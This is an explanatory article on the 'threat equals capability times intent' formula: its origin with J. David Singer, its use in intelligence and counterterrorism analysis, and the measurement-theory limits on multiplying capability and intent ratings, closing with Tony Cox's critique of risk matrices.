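# Threat as capability times intent: the formula, its logic and its uses

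## What does it mean to say that threat is capability times intent?

"Threat = capability × intent" is a rule of thumb in intelligence and defence analysis. Capability is what an actor could do if it tried, given its means, skill and access. Intent is the actor's aim or readiness to do harm. Analysts who use the rule judge the two separately and treat the threat as their product, so the threat is large when an actor is both able and willing to do harm, and small when either is missing. The rule's exact meaning depends on how one interprets the word "threat" and the multiplication sign.

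The political scientist J. David Singer published the formula in 1958, and it has long been in common use. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, remembers it as a widely accepted adage from her time as a defence analyst. Vandepeer (2011), in *Rethinking Threat*, a doctoral thesis on intelligence analysis, compares it to the means, motive and opportunity that police detectives ask about, but notes that detectives mostly use their list to find suspects for something that has already happened, while intelligence analysts use theirs to assess future attacks. Many of those attacks will never come, which makes the analyst's judgment much harder to check than the detective's.

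### Capability, intent, risk and expected loss

The US Department of Homeland Security's lexicon of risk terms (DHS, 2010) officially defines most of the words involved. It defines capability as the means to accomplish a mission, function or objective, and an adversary's capability as its ability to attack with a particular method. A group may be expert with explosives but unable to use pathogens, and a single figure for its capability would miss that difference.

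Intent is harder to define. The DHS entry defines it as a state of mind or a desire to achieve an objective, then notes that the word often refers to the likelihood that an adversary will attempt a particular type of attack. A strong desire to attack doesn't always make an attempt likely, since a group may badly want to attack but hold off for years because it expects to fail. When intent is expressed as a number, it is usually the probability that the actor will try.

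Risk is broader than threat because it includes both the likelihood of an unwanted outcome and its consequence, meaning the loss if the attack succeeds. A gang that is certain to break into an empty warehouse poses a high threat but very little risk. The most common way to quantify risk is expected loss, which is the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. If there is a 9% chance of losing $1 million and otherwise nothing happens, the expected loss is $90,000. This is the average over many such cases, and the loss in any single case is either $1 million or nothing.

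### Three senses of "threat"

A threat can be a danger that somebody perceives or a conditional warning that somebody issues, such as "do this, or I will hurt you". Landau-Wells (2024), in *Building from the Brain*, an article on threat perception in international relations, calls these "threat-as-danger" and "threat-as-signal", and credits an earlier version of the distinction to the political scientist David Baldwin. As she recounts it, Baldwin (1971), in *Thinking about threats*, noticed that game theorists used the word for something A does to change B's behaviour, while social psychologists used it for B's anticipation of harm. Both groups would write "A threatens B" but mean different things by it. In the psychologists' sense, B can feel threatened even if A does nothing or does not exist.

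Ramsey (1974), in *Social Psychological Threat Research*, also found a wide variety of definitions and sorted them roughly into two groups. According to Landau-Wells, the confusion has since grown, and some scholars now use "threat" to mean only offensive military capabilities, which leaves intent out of the definition.

The formula is about perceived danger. An attacker who plans a surprise has both capability and intent but issues no warning, and a bluffer issues a warning with no intent to carry it out. A warning is therefore one piece of evidence about intent, and sometimes poor evidence. Whoever receives one has to ask much the same two questions about the sender as the formula does. *Deterrence and Perception*, an essay on how such warnings go wrong, describes deterrence as resting on the harm one side can inflict and the perceived probability that it will, and adds that deterrence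 can misfire when the two sides hold different beliefs about either.

People who calculate risk also use "threat" to mean the probability of an attack. The DHS lexicon defines a threat in general as a person, entity, action or occurrence with the potential to do harm. For calculations, a note in the lexicon equates the threat of a deliberate attack with the likelihood that an adversary attempts one, taking both intent and capability into account. The full note also appears in the IADC Lexicon, an online glossary.

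People often read Singer's formula in this last sense, but his wording does not quite support that reading. Vandepeer quotes the original as "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". The popular version leaves out "perception" and "estimated", so it seems to describe the adversary, whereas Singer was describing how the adversary looks to someone else. Two governments can perceive very different amounts of danger from the same neighbour and both report their perceptions accurately.

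The missing words matter even though a probability can also be an estimate. The DHS lexicon allows for subjective probability, a personal degree of belief, and gives the example of analysts who put a 10% chance on an attack within the next five years. Because that estimate names an event and a period, others can check it against what happens. If the analysts say "10%" on a hundred occasions, about ten attacks should follow. A perception of danger can't be checked this way, even if it is the product of two other perceptions.

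### Three readings of the multiplication sign

On the loosest reading, the multiplication sign means only that a threat requires both capability and intent. Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence whom Vandepeer quotes, wrote in 1998 that "if either one is zero, the threat is zero". The DHS lexicon makes a similar point without arithmetic. An adversary may intend harm but lack the capability, while a threat has both. Most analysts have probably used the formula this way. Vandepeer describes capability and intent as the framework within which they thought, and does not claim that they calculated a product.

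The claim that a threat requires both capability and intent is hard to dispute, but it doesn't justify multiplying them, because many other rules also require both. One such rule takes the smaller of the two numbers. Under that rule, an actor with capability 0.9 and intent 0.1 scores 0.1, while an actor with 0.3 for each scores 0.3. Under multiplication, both actors score 0.09.

The formula is also easier to extend as a slogan than as arithmetic. *Terrorist Threat Analysis* (2009), a handbook article on non-state adversaries, defines threat as the product of capability, intent and authority to engage a specific target. In a checklist, authority is just one more item to consider, but in a multiplication it lowers the result whenever its value is below 1. If authority is 0.5, a threat score of 0.09 falls to 0.045, even though the actor has not changed. An analyst who adds the factor therefore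 has to check whether the old figure for intent already allowed for it.

The formula can also be read as a scoring rule. An assessor rates capability and intent as low, medium or high, converts the ratings to 1, 2 or 3, and multiplies them. The DHS lexicon calls such methods semi-quantitative and warns that their numbers do not keep their meaning in other contexts. The two actors show why. If the assessor counts 0.9 as high, 0.3 as medium and 0.1 as low, the strong but reluctant actor scores 3 × 1 = 3 and the middling one scores higher, at 2 × 2 = 4. A colleague who counts 0.3 as low gives the middling actor 1 × 1 = 1, which reverses the ranking without any new information about either actor. Scoring does make assessors ask the same questions about every actor on a long list, and a rough first sort may be all they want from it.

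The strictest reading makes the formula a probability calculation. Let intent be the probability that the actor attempts an attack, and let capability be the probability that the attack succeeds if the actor attempts it. Then

probability of a successful attack = probability of an attempt × probability of success, given an attempt.

For the strong and reluctant actor that is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, or 9%. The multiplication follows a basic rule of probability. The analyst still has to justify using judgments of "capability" and "intent" as those two probabilities, which is valid only under demanding conditions.

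On this reading, the product of capability and intent is the probability of a *successful* attack. The DHS lexicon instead uses "threat" for the probability that an attack is attempted and "vulnerability" for the probability that an attempt succeeds. In those terms, the number for intent is the threat and the number for capability is the vulnerability, so their product is neither.

The other is that a probability of success describes an actor and a target together. In the lexicon's example, guards fail to stop an attack with probability 0.1 and security equipment fails with probability 0.3, so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Without the guards, it succeeds with probability 0.3, even though the attackers have the same skill and weapons. So "capability 0.9" means little unless the target is specified. Vandepeer similarly complains that intelligence analysts in general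 concentrate on the actor who threatens and tend to assume, without spelling it out, who or what is under threat.

Greenhough suggests that Singer's equation resembles the standard risk rating, which multiplies the probability of an event by its impact. The resemblance holds if capability measures how much damage the actor could do rather than its chance of success. The product is then an expected loss. An actor with a 10% chance of attacking and the power to destroy 90% of something creates an expected loss of 9%, the same as an actor with a 30% chance of attacking and the power to destroy 30%. A firm with hundreds of warehouses might reasonably treat these two threats as equal, but a country with one capital city would not.

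### Two actors with the same product

Suppose 0.09 is read as the chance of a successful attack, and each actor makes at most one attempt a year. Over a hundred comparable years, the strong but reluctant actor, A, tries ten times on average and succeeds nine times. The middling actor, B, tries thirty times and also succeeds nine times, but their histories differ in almost every other way. B's twenty-one failed attacks will frighten people and perhaps hurt some of them, but investigators can also learn from them how B works. A fails only once. It does nothing in most years, and there is very little evidence to show whether its intent is 0.1 or 0.2.

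That uncertainty matters a great deal in A's case and rather less in B's, as a few small changes show.

| Change | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Intent rises by 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| Capability falls by 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| The actor is certain to try | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |

A small increase in A's intent doubles the threat, while an equally small cut in its capability barely changes it. It therefore makes sense to keep A from wanting to attack, through deterrence or reassurance, and to watch closely for any change in its intent. The DHS lexicon defines a deterrent as a measure that makes an attempt less likely, either through the prospect of punishment or through defences that reduce the adversary's confidence. For B, a change of 0.1 in either term changes the product by the same amount,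 so cutting capability by 0.1 through guards, arrests and controls on materials is as useful as cutting intent by 0.1 through persuasion. The choice then depends on which costs less.

The multiplication works if the only question is how likely a successful attack is this year. A and B are then equal, and an insurer who pays out a fixed sum for each success could charge the same premium for both. The problem arises when someone reports only the 0.09, because the person who has to decide what to do needs the two original numbers more than their product.

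The example also assumes that capability and intent can be measured on scales where multiplying them makes sense, and that one can change while the other stays fixed, though an actor that grows stronger may well become more willing to attack. It treats 0.1 as a known quantity, when even *From the Mind to the Feet*, a US interagency collection of essays on assessing adversaries' intent, introduces intent as an elusive concept.

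## Where did the formula come from?

Singer published the equation in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in March 1958. It appears on page 94 of "Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma", an article about disarmament.

### Singer's argument about disarmament

The dilemma in the title is whether arms cause tension or tension causes arms. Governments arm because they fear each other, and every new weapon gives their neighbours another reason to be afraid. A common view in the 1950s was that disarmament could only follow a general easing of conflict. Those who think weapons keep the conflict going will want to start with disarmament instead.

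Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two governments estimates the other's capability at 0.5 and its intent at 0.2, so each perceives a threat of 0.10. One of them then buys weapons purely for its own protection, and its estimated capability rises to 0.8. The other government now perceives a threat of 0.16, although nobody has become more hostile. If it buys the same weapons in reply, both perceive a threat of 0.16, and both have spent money and feel less safe. They could have halved the original threat by cutting capability to 0.25 or intent to 0.1, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either option.

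Singer proposed to reduce threat by reducing capability. According to Greenhough's summary of the article, perceived threat falls to zero if either term does, and Singer concluded that states should transfer their weapons to United Nations custody instead of dismantling them or converting them to other uses.

Because the formula uses estimated capability, a government that secretly destroys half its missiles does not reduce the threat its rivals perceive. Rivals would see a handover to an outside body, so their estimates could fall along with the arsenals. But the estimates would fall only as far as each side trusted the count, since a government might keep some weapons back.

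The plan didn't catch on. In Greenhough's view, the fall of the Soviet Union finally brought the Cold War product of capability and intent to zero by removing the intent. The weapons remained, however, so the perceived threat could stay low only while other governments kept believing that the weapons' new owner meant no harm.

Singer also applied the idea to particular countries. According to Vandepeer, he considered whether American decision-makers would see the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and Egypt as threats, given their leaders' intentions and whether they had nuclear weapons. In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons. Britain therefore had the capability but, as an ally, not the intent, and Egypt lacked the capability whatever its government wanted. Forty years later Betts made the same point with newer examples. He wrote that British and French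 submarines could burn several dozen American cities, but that American warning officers spent no time worrying about this, though they did worry that Libya or Iran might attempt a nuclear attack if either ever became able to.

Every country in these examples has a known government and location, so the analyst does not have to identify the adversary.

### Capability and intent before 1958

Intelligence officers had been pairing the two terms for decades. Vandepeer points to Edwin Schwien's *Combat Intelligence* (1936), which discussed the problem of capabilities versus intentions in a review of the German Second Army at the start of the First World War. In Britain the practice seems to have developed slowly. The historian Michael Goodman, whom Vandepeer cites, describes British intelligence before the Second World War as almost purely military and concerned with what enemies could do rather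 than their political aims, though this gradually changed from the mid-1920s. Vandepeer's earliest British example is a paper on the military situation in Germany that the Committee of Imperial Defence produced in December 1928.

By August 1947, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had put intentions and capabilities together in the title of an assessment, "Soviet Interests, Intentions and Capabilities". The assessment covered the Soviet economy and capacity to wage war, the Soviet government's plans for its own security, and its aims in each region of the world.

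American officials worked in much the same way. NSC-68, a policy paper for President Truman in April 1950, set Soviet intentions and capabilities beside American ones. That November, the CIA's estimate NIE-3 set out to estimate Soviet capabilities and intentions, particularly when the Soviet Union might be ready for a general war.

The two governments shared a framework but reached different answers. Matthew Perl compared NSC-68 with British assessments of the period and found that they agreed about Soviet capabilities but disagreed about Soviet intentions. The Americans inferred intentions from communist ideology, while the British considered several factors, including what the Soviet Union did. If both governments had put numbers on capability and intent and multiplied them, their results would have differed only because they judged Soviet intentions differently.

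Singer added the multiplication sign. Vandepeer calls him the first to present the pairing as a quasi-mathematical equation, and a memorable one, which brought it into public debate. An analyst who uses capability and intent as two headings can write a chapter under each and leave the reader to combine them. The equation implies, for example, that doubling either estimate doubles the perceived threat, which the layout of NSC-68 and NIE-3 does not.

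Singer's equation also leaves out the event, date and place, so two analysts could agree on a threat of 0.16 while thinking of different wars. NIE-3, by contrast, covered a particular event, general war, and its date, and the British committee worked region by region.

It is unclear where Singer got the idea of multiplying. Greenhough wonders whether Singer took it from risk assessment or people in that field took it from him, but does not settle the question.

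### Training and law

The article's influence is just as hard to measure. Vandepeer thinks it is impossible to determine, because intelligence agencies already thought in terms of capability and intent and taught their recruits to do so. A 1970s assessment that discusses both may therefore owe nothing to Singer. Betts's statement that a threat consists of capabilities "multiplied by" intentions is better evidence that the equation itself had spread, though he could have picked it up second-hand.

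Training probably did more than any article to keep the pairing in use. Glen Segell, in a study of intelligence methods and the Madrid train bombings of 2004, attributes its survival to its record of success and its simplicity. Agencies keep losing staff, and the method lets replacements start gathering and analysing data quickly. Vandepeer argues that if analysts learn at the outset that threat means capability and intent, it is not surprising that hardly anyone has criticised the idea in depth. He went on to become training and development officer of the Australian air force's new Air Intelligence Training Flight in 2013, according to the biographical note in his *Applied Thinking for Intelligence Analysis* (2021).

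The two words also appear in legislation. Australia's Security Intelligence Organisation Act of 1979 defines foreign intelligence as intelligence about the "capabilities, intentions or activities" of a foreign power. The US National Security Act, as amended, uses almost the same list and extends it to foreign organisations, foreign persons and international terrorism. The British Intelligence Services Act of 1994 refers to "actions or intentions" but not capabilities.

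These laws show how familiar the pairing had become, but they don't support multiplying the two. They describe what intelligence agencies collect information about and join the items with "or". A report on French submarine missiles is foreign intelligence under the American definition even if France has no intention of firing them at anyone, whereas multiplying capability by intent would give the same missiles a threat of zero.

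### Opportunity, vulnerability and authority

Later writers kept Singer's two terms and added others. Opportunity is a common addition, especially in computer security. *Near-Real Time, Semi-Automated Threat Assessment of Information Environments*, a study using network traffic from 2012 to 2019, assesses attackers by their motivation, opportunity and capability.

Some of these writers also added the factors instead of multiplying them. Vandepeer cites a presentation by Peter Gasper of Idaho National Laboratory that gives threat as capability *plus* intent *plus* opportunity, and a security manual by Karim Vellani that adds intent, capability and motivation. The change would matter if anyone put numbers into the formula. Suppose one group has intent 0.9, opportunity 0.6 and no capability, and another has 0.4 for each. Adding gives the first group 1.5 and the second 1.2, but multiplying gives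 them 0 and 0.064, which reverses the order. That writers used both versions suggests that many of them meant the formula only as a list of things to consider.

In this part of the literature, vulnerability means a target's susceptibility to attack, which is looser than the DHS definition of it as a probability. Richard Pilch, writing in 2004 on bioterrorism in the United States, added it to Singer's two factors and defined threat as vulnerability × capability × intent. He noted that a vulnerability assessment works best for a specific target, such as the New York subway, but then assessed the whole country. He reasoned that the United States is vulnerable to a biological attack because it is an open society, and that intent has to be assumed because it cannot be determined accurately. He ended by asking whether threat equals capability, as it does if the other two factors are both set to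 1.

*Terrorist Threat Analysis*, by Jack Williams, adds authority to capability and intent, using the example of an al-Qaeda threat with weapons of mass destruction. Williams also argues that an adversary's culture and constituencies strongly influence the threat. Authority seems to account for a group that has a weapon and wants to do harm, but whose leaders or supporters would not approve using that weapon against that target. Listing authority separately makes analysts ask who has to approve an attack, which they could easily overlook if they thought of intent only as hatred of the enemy.

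### From states to non-state groups

Vandepeer's main objection is that intelligence agencies applied a model made for states to terrorist groups with very little scrutiny. The model had worked tolerably well against states. In 1971 Australia's Defence Committee judged it very unlikely that any Indonesian government would develop the capability or intention for a sustained attack on the Australian mainland within the decade, and it expected years of warning if either changed. That expectation was reasonable because Indonesia would have had to build a large navy and air force first, whereas the four men who bombed London's transport system in 2005 used home-made explosives.

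The deeper difficulty is that analysts have to identify an adversary before they can assess it. Vandepeer borrows three conditions for a threat from the political scientists Christopher Daase and Oliver Kessler: another identifiable actor, a recognisable intention to do harm, and some means of doing it. Singer's equation covers the intention and the means but presupposes that the actor has been identified, which is harmless when the actors are states. Vandepeer counts 195 states that could pose a threat, compared with 6.9 billion potential non-state actors, the whole population of the world at the time. Nearly all of those people are harmless, but an agency has no list to start from when it looks for the exceptions.

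Figures from MI5, Britain's domestic security service, give a more realistic idea of the problem. In 2006 its head, Eliza Manningham-Buller, said that her officers and the police were dealing with about 200 groups or networks and over 1,600 identified individuals. A year later her successor, Jonathan Evans, reported an increase of 25%, to about 2,000 people, and thought there were about as many again whom MI5 did not know of. Nobody can estimate the capability or intent of those unknown people, so an agency that adds up only the threats it knows about is in effect counting theirs as zero.

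Even when a group is known, it may be unclear who belongs to it. Brian Jackson, an analyst of terrorism, observed that officials used "Al Qaeda" for people in direct contact with Osama bin Laden, for affiliates he had helped to fund, and for strangers his statements had inspired. Where the analyst draws the boundary can greatly change the formula's result. Suppose one cell has capability 0.8 and intent 0.1, and another has capability 0.1 and intent 0.8. Assessed separately, each has a product of 0.08. An analyst who treats them as a single organisation, with the capability of the first and the intent of the second, gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, eight times as much. Either figure could be right, depending on whether the two cells would work together, and the analyst has to find that out before using the formula.

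Practitioners disagreed about which term was now harder to judge. Mike McConnell, the US Director of National Intelligence, told senators in 2007 that capability had been easy to judge and intent difficult in the Cold War, and that the reverse was true with terrorists. Jeffrey Cooper, in a study of American intelligence analysis, argued that small and agile adversaries called for more attention to intentions and plans. Vandepeer finds it striking that both sides use the same model and argue only over which half of it to work on.

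Official inquiries also treated threat as a matter of capability and intent. Philip Flood's 2004 review of Australian intelligence concluded that the agencies should have known more, before December 2001, about the developing capabilities and intentions of Jemaah Islamiyah, the group that bombed Bali in 2002. The 9/11 Commission recommended a counterterrorism centre that would compare enemy capabilities and intentions with American defences. Vandepeer complains that such inquiries judged intelligence agencies by the agencies' own concept of threat, and so never examined whether the concept was any good.

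He still considers the model useful as long as its users state its limits, and he doesn't say that analysts should stop asking about capability and intent. He quotes the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. But he doesn't accept foiled plots as proof that the model works, since by the same reasoning every successful attack would prove that it doesn't.

There are good reasons to keep the formula. New analysts can learn it in minutes and use it to see what is missing from a file. If an agency has forty pages on a group's weapons and nothing on its aims, it clearly needs to collect information on the aims next. The formula's defenders can also answer part of the objection about unknown actors, because finding suspects and choosing among them are separate jobs. MI5 could hardly watch 2,000 people equally closely, and asking what each of them could do,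 and whether they mean to do it, is a sensible way to start choosing. A service with 2,000 suspects arguably needs a quick sorting rule more than a foreign ministry with 195 countries to assess does.

The formula does not help an agency decide how much effort to reserve for people not yet on the list. For that, Vandepeer turns to approaches that start from the vulnerability of possible targets, or from the environment or situation in which attacks arise, rather than from a known actor.

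## When is it valid to multiply capability by intent?

Multiplying capability by intent gives the exact probability of a successful attack if intent is the probability of an attempt and capability is the probability that an attempt, once made, succeeds. This is the chain rule, P(successful attack) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt), where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose that over 100 months a group tries to attack a port in 10 and succeeds in 8 of those. It tries in 10/100 of the months and succeeds in 8/10 of the months in which it tries. Multiplying the fractions cancels the 10s and gives 8/100, the share of months with a successful attack.

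Multiplying P(A) by P(B) gives the probability of both events only if they are independent. The chain rule, P(A) × P(B given A), works even when they aren't, because its second term already includes any connection between them. But that term has to be the probability that the group succeeds on the occasions when it tries, which a general capability score doesn't measure.

The group in the example probably chose its ten months with care. Suppose it had someone inside the port only during those months, when it would succeed 8 times, and that in the other ninety it would have succeeded one time in five, or 18 times in all, had it tried. Its chance of success if it tried in a month picked at random is then (8 + 18)/100 = 0.26. Multiplying that by an intent of 0.1 gives 2.6%, about a third of the true 8%. The missing 5.4 percentage points are the covariance between trying and being able to succeed,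 which measures how far the two rise and fall together. Multiplying would overstate the threat from a group that attacks only when the police are closing in, because it tries when it is weakest.

Threat files mostly contain general judgments about a group's weapons, training and money. The chain rule requires a narrower judgment of how often a particular attack would succeed if the group tried it at a time of its own choosing. Analysts can rarely work this out from data, but they can at least ask their experts to estimate it.

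The rule extends to longer chains of events as long as each probability is estimated assuming that all the earlier events have happened. If a group has a 0.2 chance of obtaining a nerve agent, a 0.5 chance of using it once it has it, and a 0.4 chance of succeeding if it does, the chance of a successful attack is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04. The calculation is not valid if an analyst bases the middle term on the group's intent today, while it has no nerve agent, because that estimate doesn't assume the group has obtained one.

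The terms must also cover the same event and period. If a group makes three attempts a year, each with a 0.4 chance of success, the product is 1.2, which can be the average number of successes per year but can't be a probability.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Few threat files contain probabilities. Most contain ratings, and whether it is valid to multiply them depends on the type of scale used. The psychologist S. S. Stevens worked out the usual classification in the 1940s. It has three types of scale besides nominal scales, which only name categories. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, sets out the operations that each type permits.

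| Scale | Example | What can change freely | What the numbers support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Places in a race | Any renumbering that keeps the order | Higher or lower |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | The unit and the zero | Also sums and differences |
| Ratio | Weight, distance | The unit | Also products and ratios |

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) summarises Stevens's principle as using only statistics that stay the same when one legitimate set of numbers replaces another. The ratio of two temperatures, for example, depends on where the scale puts zero. The ratio of 20°C to 10°C is 2, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36.

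Ratings of capability and intent are usually ordinal, and multiplying them can reverse a ranking. Suppose an assessor uses five ranks and puts X in the top rank for capability and the bottom rank for intent, and Y in the second-lowest rank for both.

| Numbers given to the five ranks | X | Y | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 × 2 = 4 | X |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Y |
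| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16 × 1 = 16 | 2 × 2 = 4 | X |

Krisper lists all three numberings among the ways to label ordinal ranks. X and Y change places even though the judgments are the same in every row. Krisper also lists a numbering from −2 to 2, under which an actor ranked lowest on both capability and intent would score 4, the same as an actor ranked highest on both.

A defender of scoring could answer that the numbers aren't arbitrary, because the bottom rank for intent should be 0 if it means "none" and more than 0 if it means "slight". That is correct, but the assessor needs evidence that the actors in that rank have no intent, or only slight intent. She would also have to justify the gaps between the ranks. Once she can show that the top rank for capability means five times as much capability as the bottom one, her scale is no longer merely ordinal.

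Statisticians also dispute how strictly to apply Stevens's classification. Velleman and Wilkinson complain in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who use it ignore both the early criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. Narens and Luce are far more sympathetic to the approach in *Measurement* (1986), a review of measurement theory, but they too say it is unclear when Stevens's test is an adequate guide to what is meaningful.

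It seems better to treat the principle as a check than as a ban. An assessor can try a few sets of numbers for the ratings and see whether the ranking holds. If one actor rates at least as high as another on both capability and intent, it will never fall behind under any increasing set of positive numbers, so there is no need to multiply. The ranking can change only for mixed pairs, where one actor is stronger and the other more willing, and these are the pairs for which people most want a formula. If ratings were spread evenly over five ranks and capability were unrelated to intent, about a third of pairs would be mixed.

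Ratio scales avoid the problem. Suppose one group has 40 trained members and a 0.2 chance of attacking, while another has 15 members and a 0.5 chance. Their products are 8 and 7.5. If the analyst counts members in dozens and writes intent as a percentage, the products become about 66.7 and 62.5, and the larger group's product is still higher by the same proportion. Multiplying every capability by *a* and every intent by *b* multiplies every product by *ab*, which can't change their order, so capability and intent don't need a common unit.

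The capability and intent scales need true zeros. Suppose two groups have threat scores of 40 × 0.2 = 8 and 15 × 0.5 = 7.5, where the first number is headcount. An interval scale allows adding 10 to both headcounts, but the scores then become 50 × 0.2 = 10 and 25 × 0.5 = 12.5, so the smaller group now has the higher threat score.

A ratio scale can still measure the wrong thing. Headcount has a true zero, but multiplying it by intent assumes that the harm a group can do is proportional to its membership. If harm grows only with the square root of membership, the products are about 1.3 for the larger group and 1.9 for the smaller.

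### Sums, minimums and thresholds

Multiplication is one possible aggregation rule, a way of combining several factors into one judgment. Three other common rules are adding the two terms, taking the smaller of them, and checking whether both exceed a set level. The three actors below are scored from 0 to 1 on capability and intent, and the set level is 0.3.

| Actor | Capability, intent | Product | Sum | Minimum | Both above 0.3? |
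|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.95, 0.2 | 0.19 | 1.15 | 0.2 | No |
| K | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.28 | 1.10 | 0.4 | Yes |
| L | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.5 | Yes |

The sum puts J first, the product K and the minimum L. Each rule goes with a different view of how attacks come about.

If threat is the product of capability and intent, each term scales the effect of the other. Halving intent offsets doubling capability, and extra weapons add more to the threat when the actor holding them is likely to use them.

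Adding capability and intent treats them as separate contributions to the danger that trade off at a fixed rate, so an actor with no capability still scores whatever its intent contributes. That sounds wrong for an attack this week, but it may be reasonable if the ratings are signs of future trouble and a hostile group could buy weapons later. Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* describes the additive model as central to decisions with several criteria. According to *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the management blog Eight to Late, simple sums can beat expert intuition, but only if somebody checks their predictions against what happens. For rare attacks, that check may take decades.

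Taking the minimum treats the lower rating as a bottleneck. More explosives don't help a group whose only bomber is losing his nerve, so only a change in the lower rating matters. This rule puts Y ahead of X under all three numberings in the earlier table, because renumbering both scales in the same way leaves the order of the minimums unchanged. But using it requires deciding whether "medium" capability is more than, less than or equal to "medium" intent, and it isn't obvious what that would mean.

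A threshold rule avoids even that comparison. "At least the third rank on both capability and intent" means the same thing whatever numbers are assigned to the ranks. The rule suits a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to open an investigation, but using it assumes that nothing below the threshold matters much. It also gives the same result for K as for an actor with 1 for both terms, and it can give different results for two actors that are nearly identical.

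The rules also respond differently to a change in capability. If K's capability rises by 0.1, its product rises by 0.04 and its sum by 0.1, while the other two results do not change. An analyst who knows whether K's attacks fail for lack of skill or for lack of volunteers has some basis for choosing between the rules.

### Why rankings cannot separate a product from a sum

One way to look for the right rule is to ask experienced analysts to rank many actors and see which rule fits their rankings. The theory of conjoint measurement, which mathematicians and psychologists developed in the 1960s, deals with this kind of problem. It can be used to test whether separate scales for the factors, plus a rule for combining them, could reproduce a given ranking of combinations.

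For products and sums, the answer turns on a property of logarithms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(capability × intent) = log(capability) + log(intent).

A larger positive number has a larger logarithm, so taking logarithms doesn't change how positive numbers rank. Suppose an analyst gives one actor 8 for capability and 2 for intent, and another 4 and 8. The products are 16 and 32. The base-2 logarithms of the same scores add up to 3 + 1 = 4 and 2 + 3 = 5. Someone who sees only that the second actor ranks higher can't tell whether the analyst multiplied the original scores or added their logarithms.

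This is consistent with the sum and the product ranking J and K differently, because there both rules used the same scores, fixed in advance. An observer who sees only a ranking doesn't know the scores behind it, and can suppose whichever ones make the rule produce that ranking.

Tversky (1967), in *A General Theory of Polynomial Conjoint Measurement*, discusses a psychological theory that closely resembles Singer's formula. Clark Hull's theory of behaviour made performance the product of learning, drive and incentive, so a rat that knows the maze but isn't hungry won't run it. Tversky notes that Hull's model is equivalent to an additive one, "provided all values are positive". Luce and Narens (1983) likewise call the sum of logarithms an equally satisfactory way to represent a product. Physicists happen to multiply density by volume to get mass, while psychologists and economists usually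 prefer to add.

The exception is zero, which has no logarithm. Suppose two actors have no hostile intent, and one has a much larger arsenal. Adding capability and intent ranks the actor with the larger arsenal as the greater threat, while multiplying them gives both actors a threat of zero. Betts's remark that American warning officers spent no time on British and French submarines is therefore evidence against adding, if the officers really put allied intent at zero.

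Rankings can also rule out both a sum and a product of positive terms. Among the conditions that Narens and Luce set out for a ranking is independence. If one actor ranks above another with the same intent, it must still rank above it when their shared level of intent changes. Scoring threat as the lower of capability and intent breaks this condition. Actors with capabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 tie when both have an intent of 0.1, but the more capable actor ranks higher when both have an intent of 0.8.

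Another requirement, the Thomsen condition, is that common terms cancel. Suppose each actor is written as a pair (capability, intent). If (6, 2) is as threatening as (4, 3), and (4, 5) is as threatening as (10, 2), then (6, 5) must be as threatening as (10, 3). Multiplication fits this pattern, since the two products are equal in each comparison (12, 20 and 30). An analyst whose judgments repeatedly violate the pattern is neither multiplying nor adding capability and intent.

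Going further requires data that measure amounts. Tversky distinguishes these from data that give only an order, and a model must also reproduce the amounts when they are available. Counts of successful attacks would be suitable data. If the count doubles whenever attempts double, at every level of skill, then it is a product of attempts and skill rather than a sum.

Because of the logarithm, adding scores can amount to multiplying the quantities they represent. Carmakers who follow the safety standard ISO 26262 rate a hazard's severity, exposure and controllability and add the ranks, which Krisper describes as logarithmic. Suppose each rank stands for ten times as much as the one below. Ranks 3 and 2 then mean 1,000 and 100, with a product of 100,000, and ranks 4 and 1 mean 10,000 and 10, with the same product. Adding the ranks correctly gives both pairs the same score, 5. Multiplying the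 ranks gives 6 and 4, which wrongly implies that the products differ. Krisper criticises another engineering method, failure mode and effects analysis, for multiplying its ordinal ranks.

### Cox's critique of risk matrices

"What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008), by the risk analyst Tony Cox, is the best-known criticism of this kind of scoring. A risk matrix is a grid of green, yellow, red or other coloured cells, with probability along one side and consequence along the other. Cox's results concern those two quantities, but the mathematics applies to any two quantities between 0 and 1 that are multiplied together, including capability and intent. Cox also criticised the usual formula for terrorism risk in a separate paper that year.

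Cox found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. This is mainly because very different risks share a cell, which he called range compression. A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. The small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the large one. Under an American military standard, both would arguably fall in the highest frequency category, so the matrix would rank the large leak higher because each spill is worse.

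Cox then asked what a matrix must look like to avoid the worst mistakes. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) takes readers through his argument, which rests on three requirements:

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green one.
- Betweenness: a small rise in both quantities can't take a risk straight from green to red.
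- Consistent colouring: as far as the grid allows, equal risks get the same colour, with exceptions only in the middle category.

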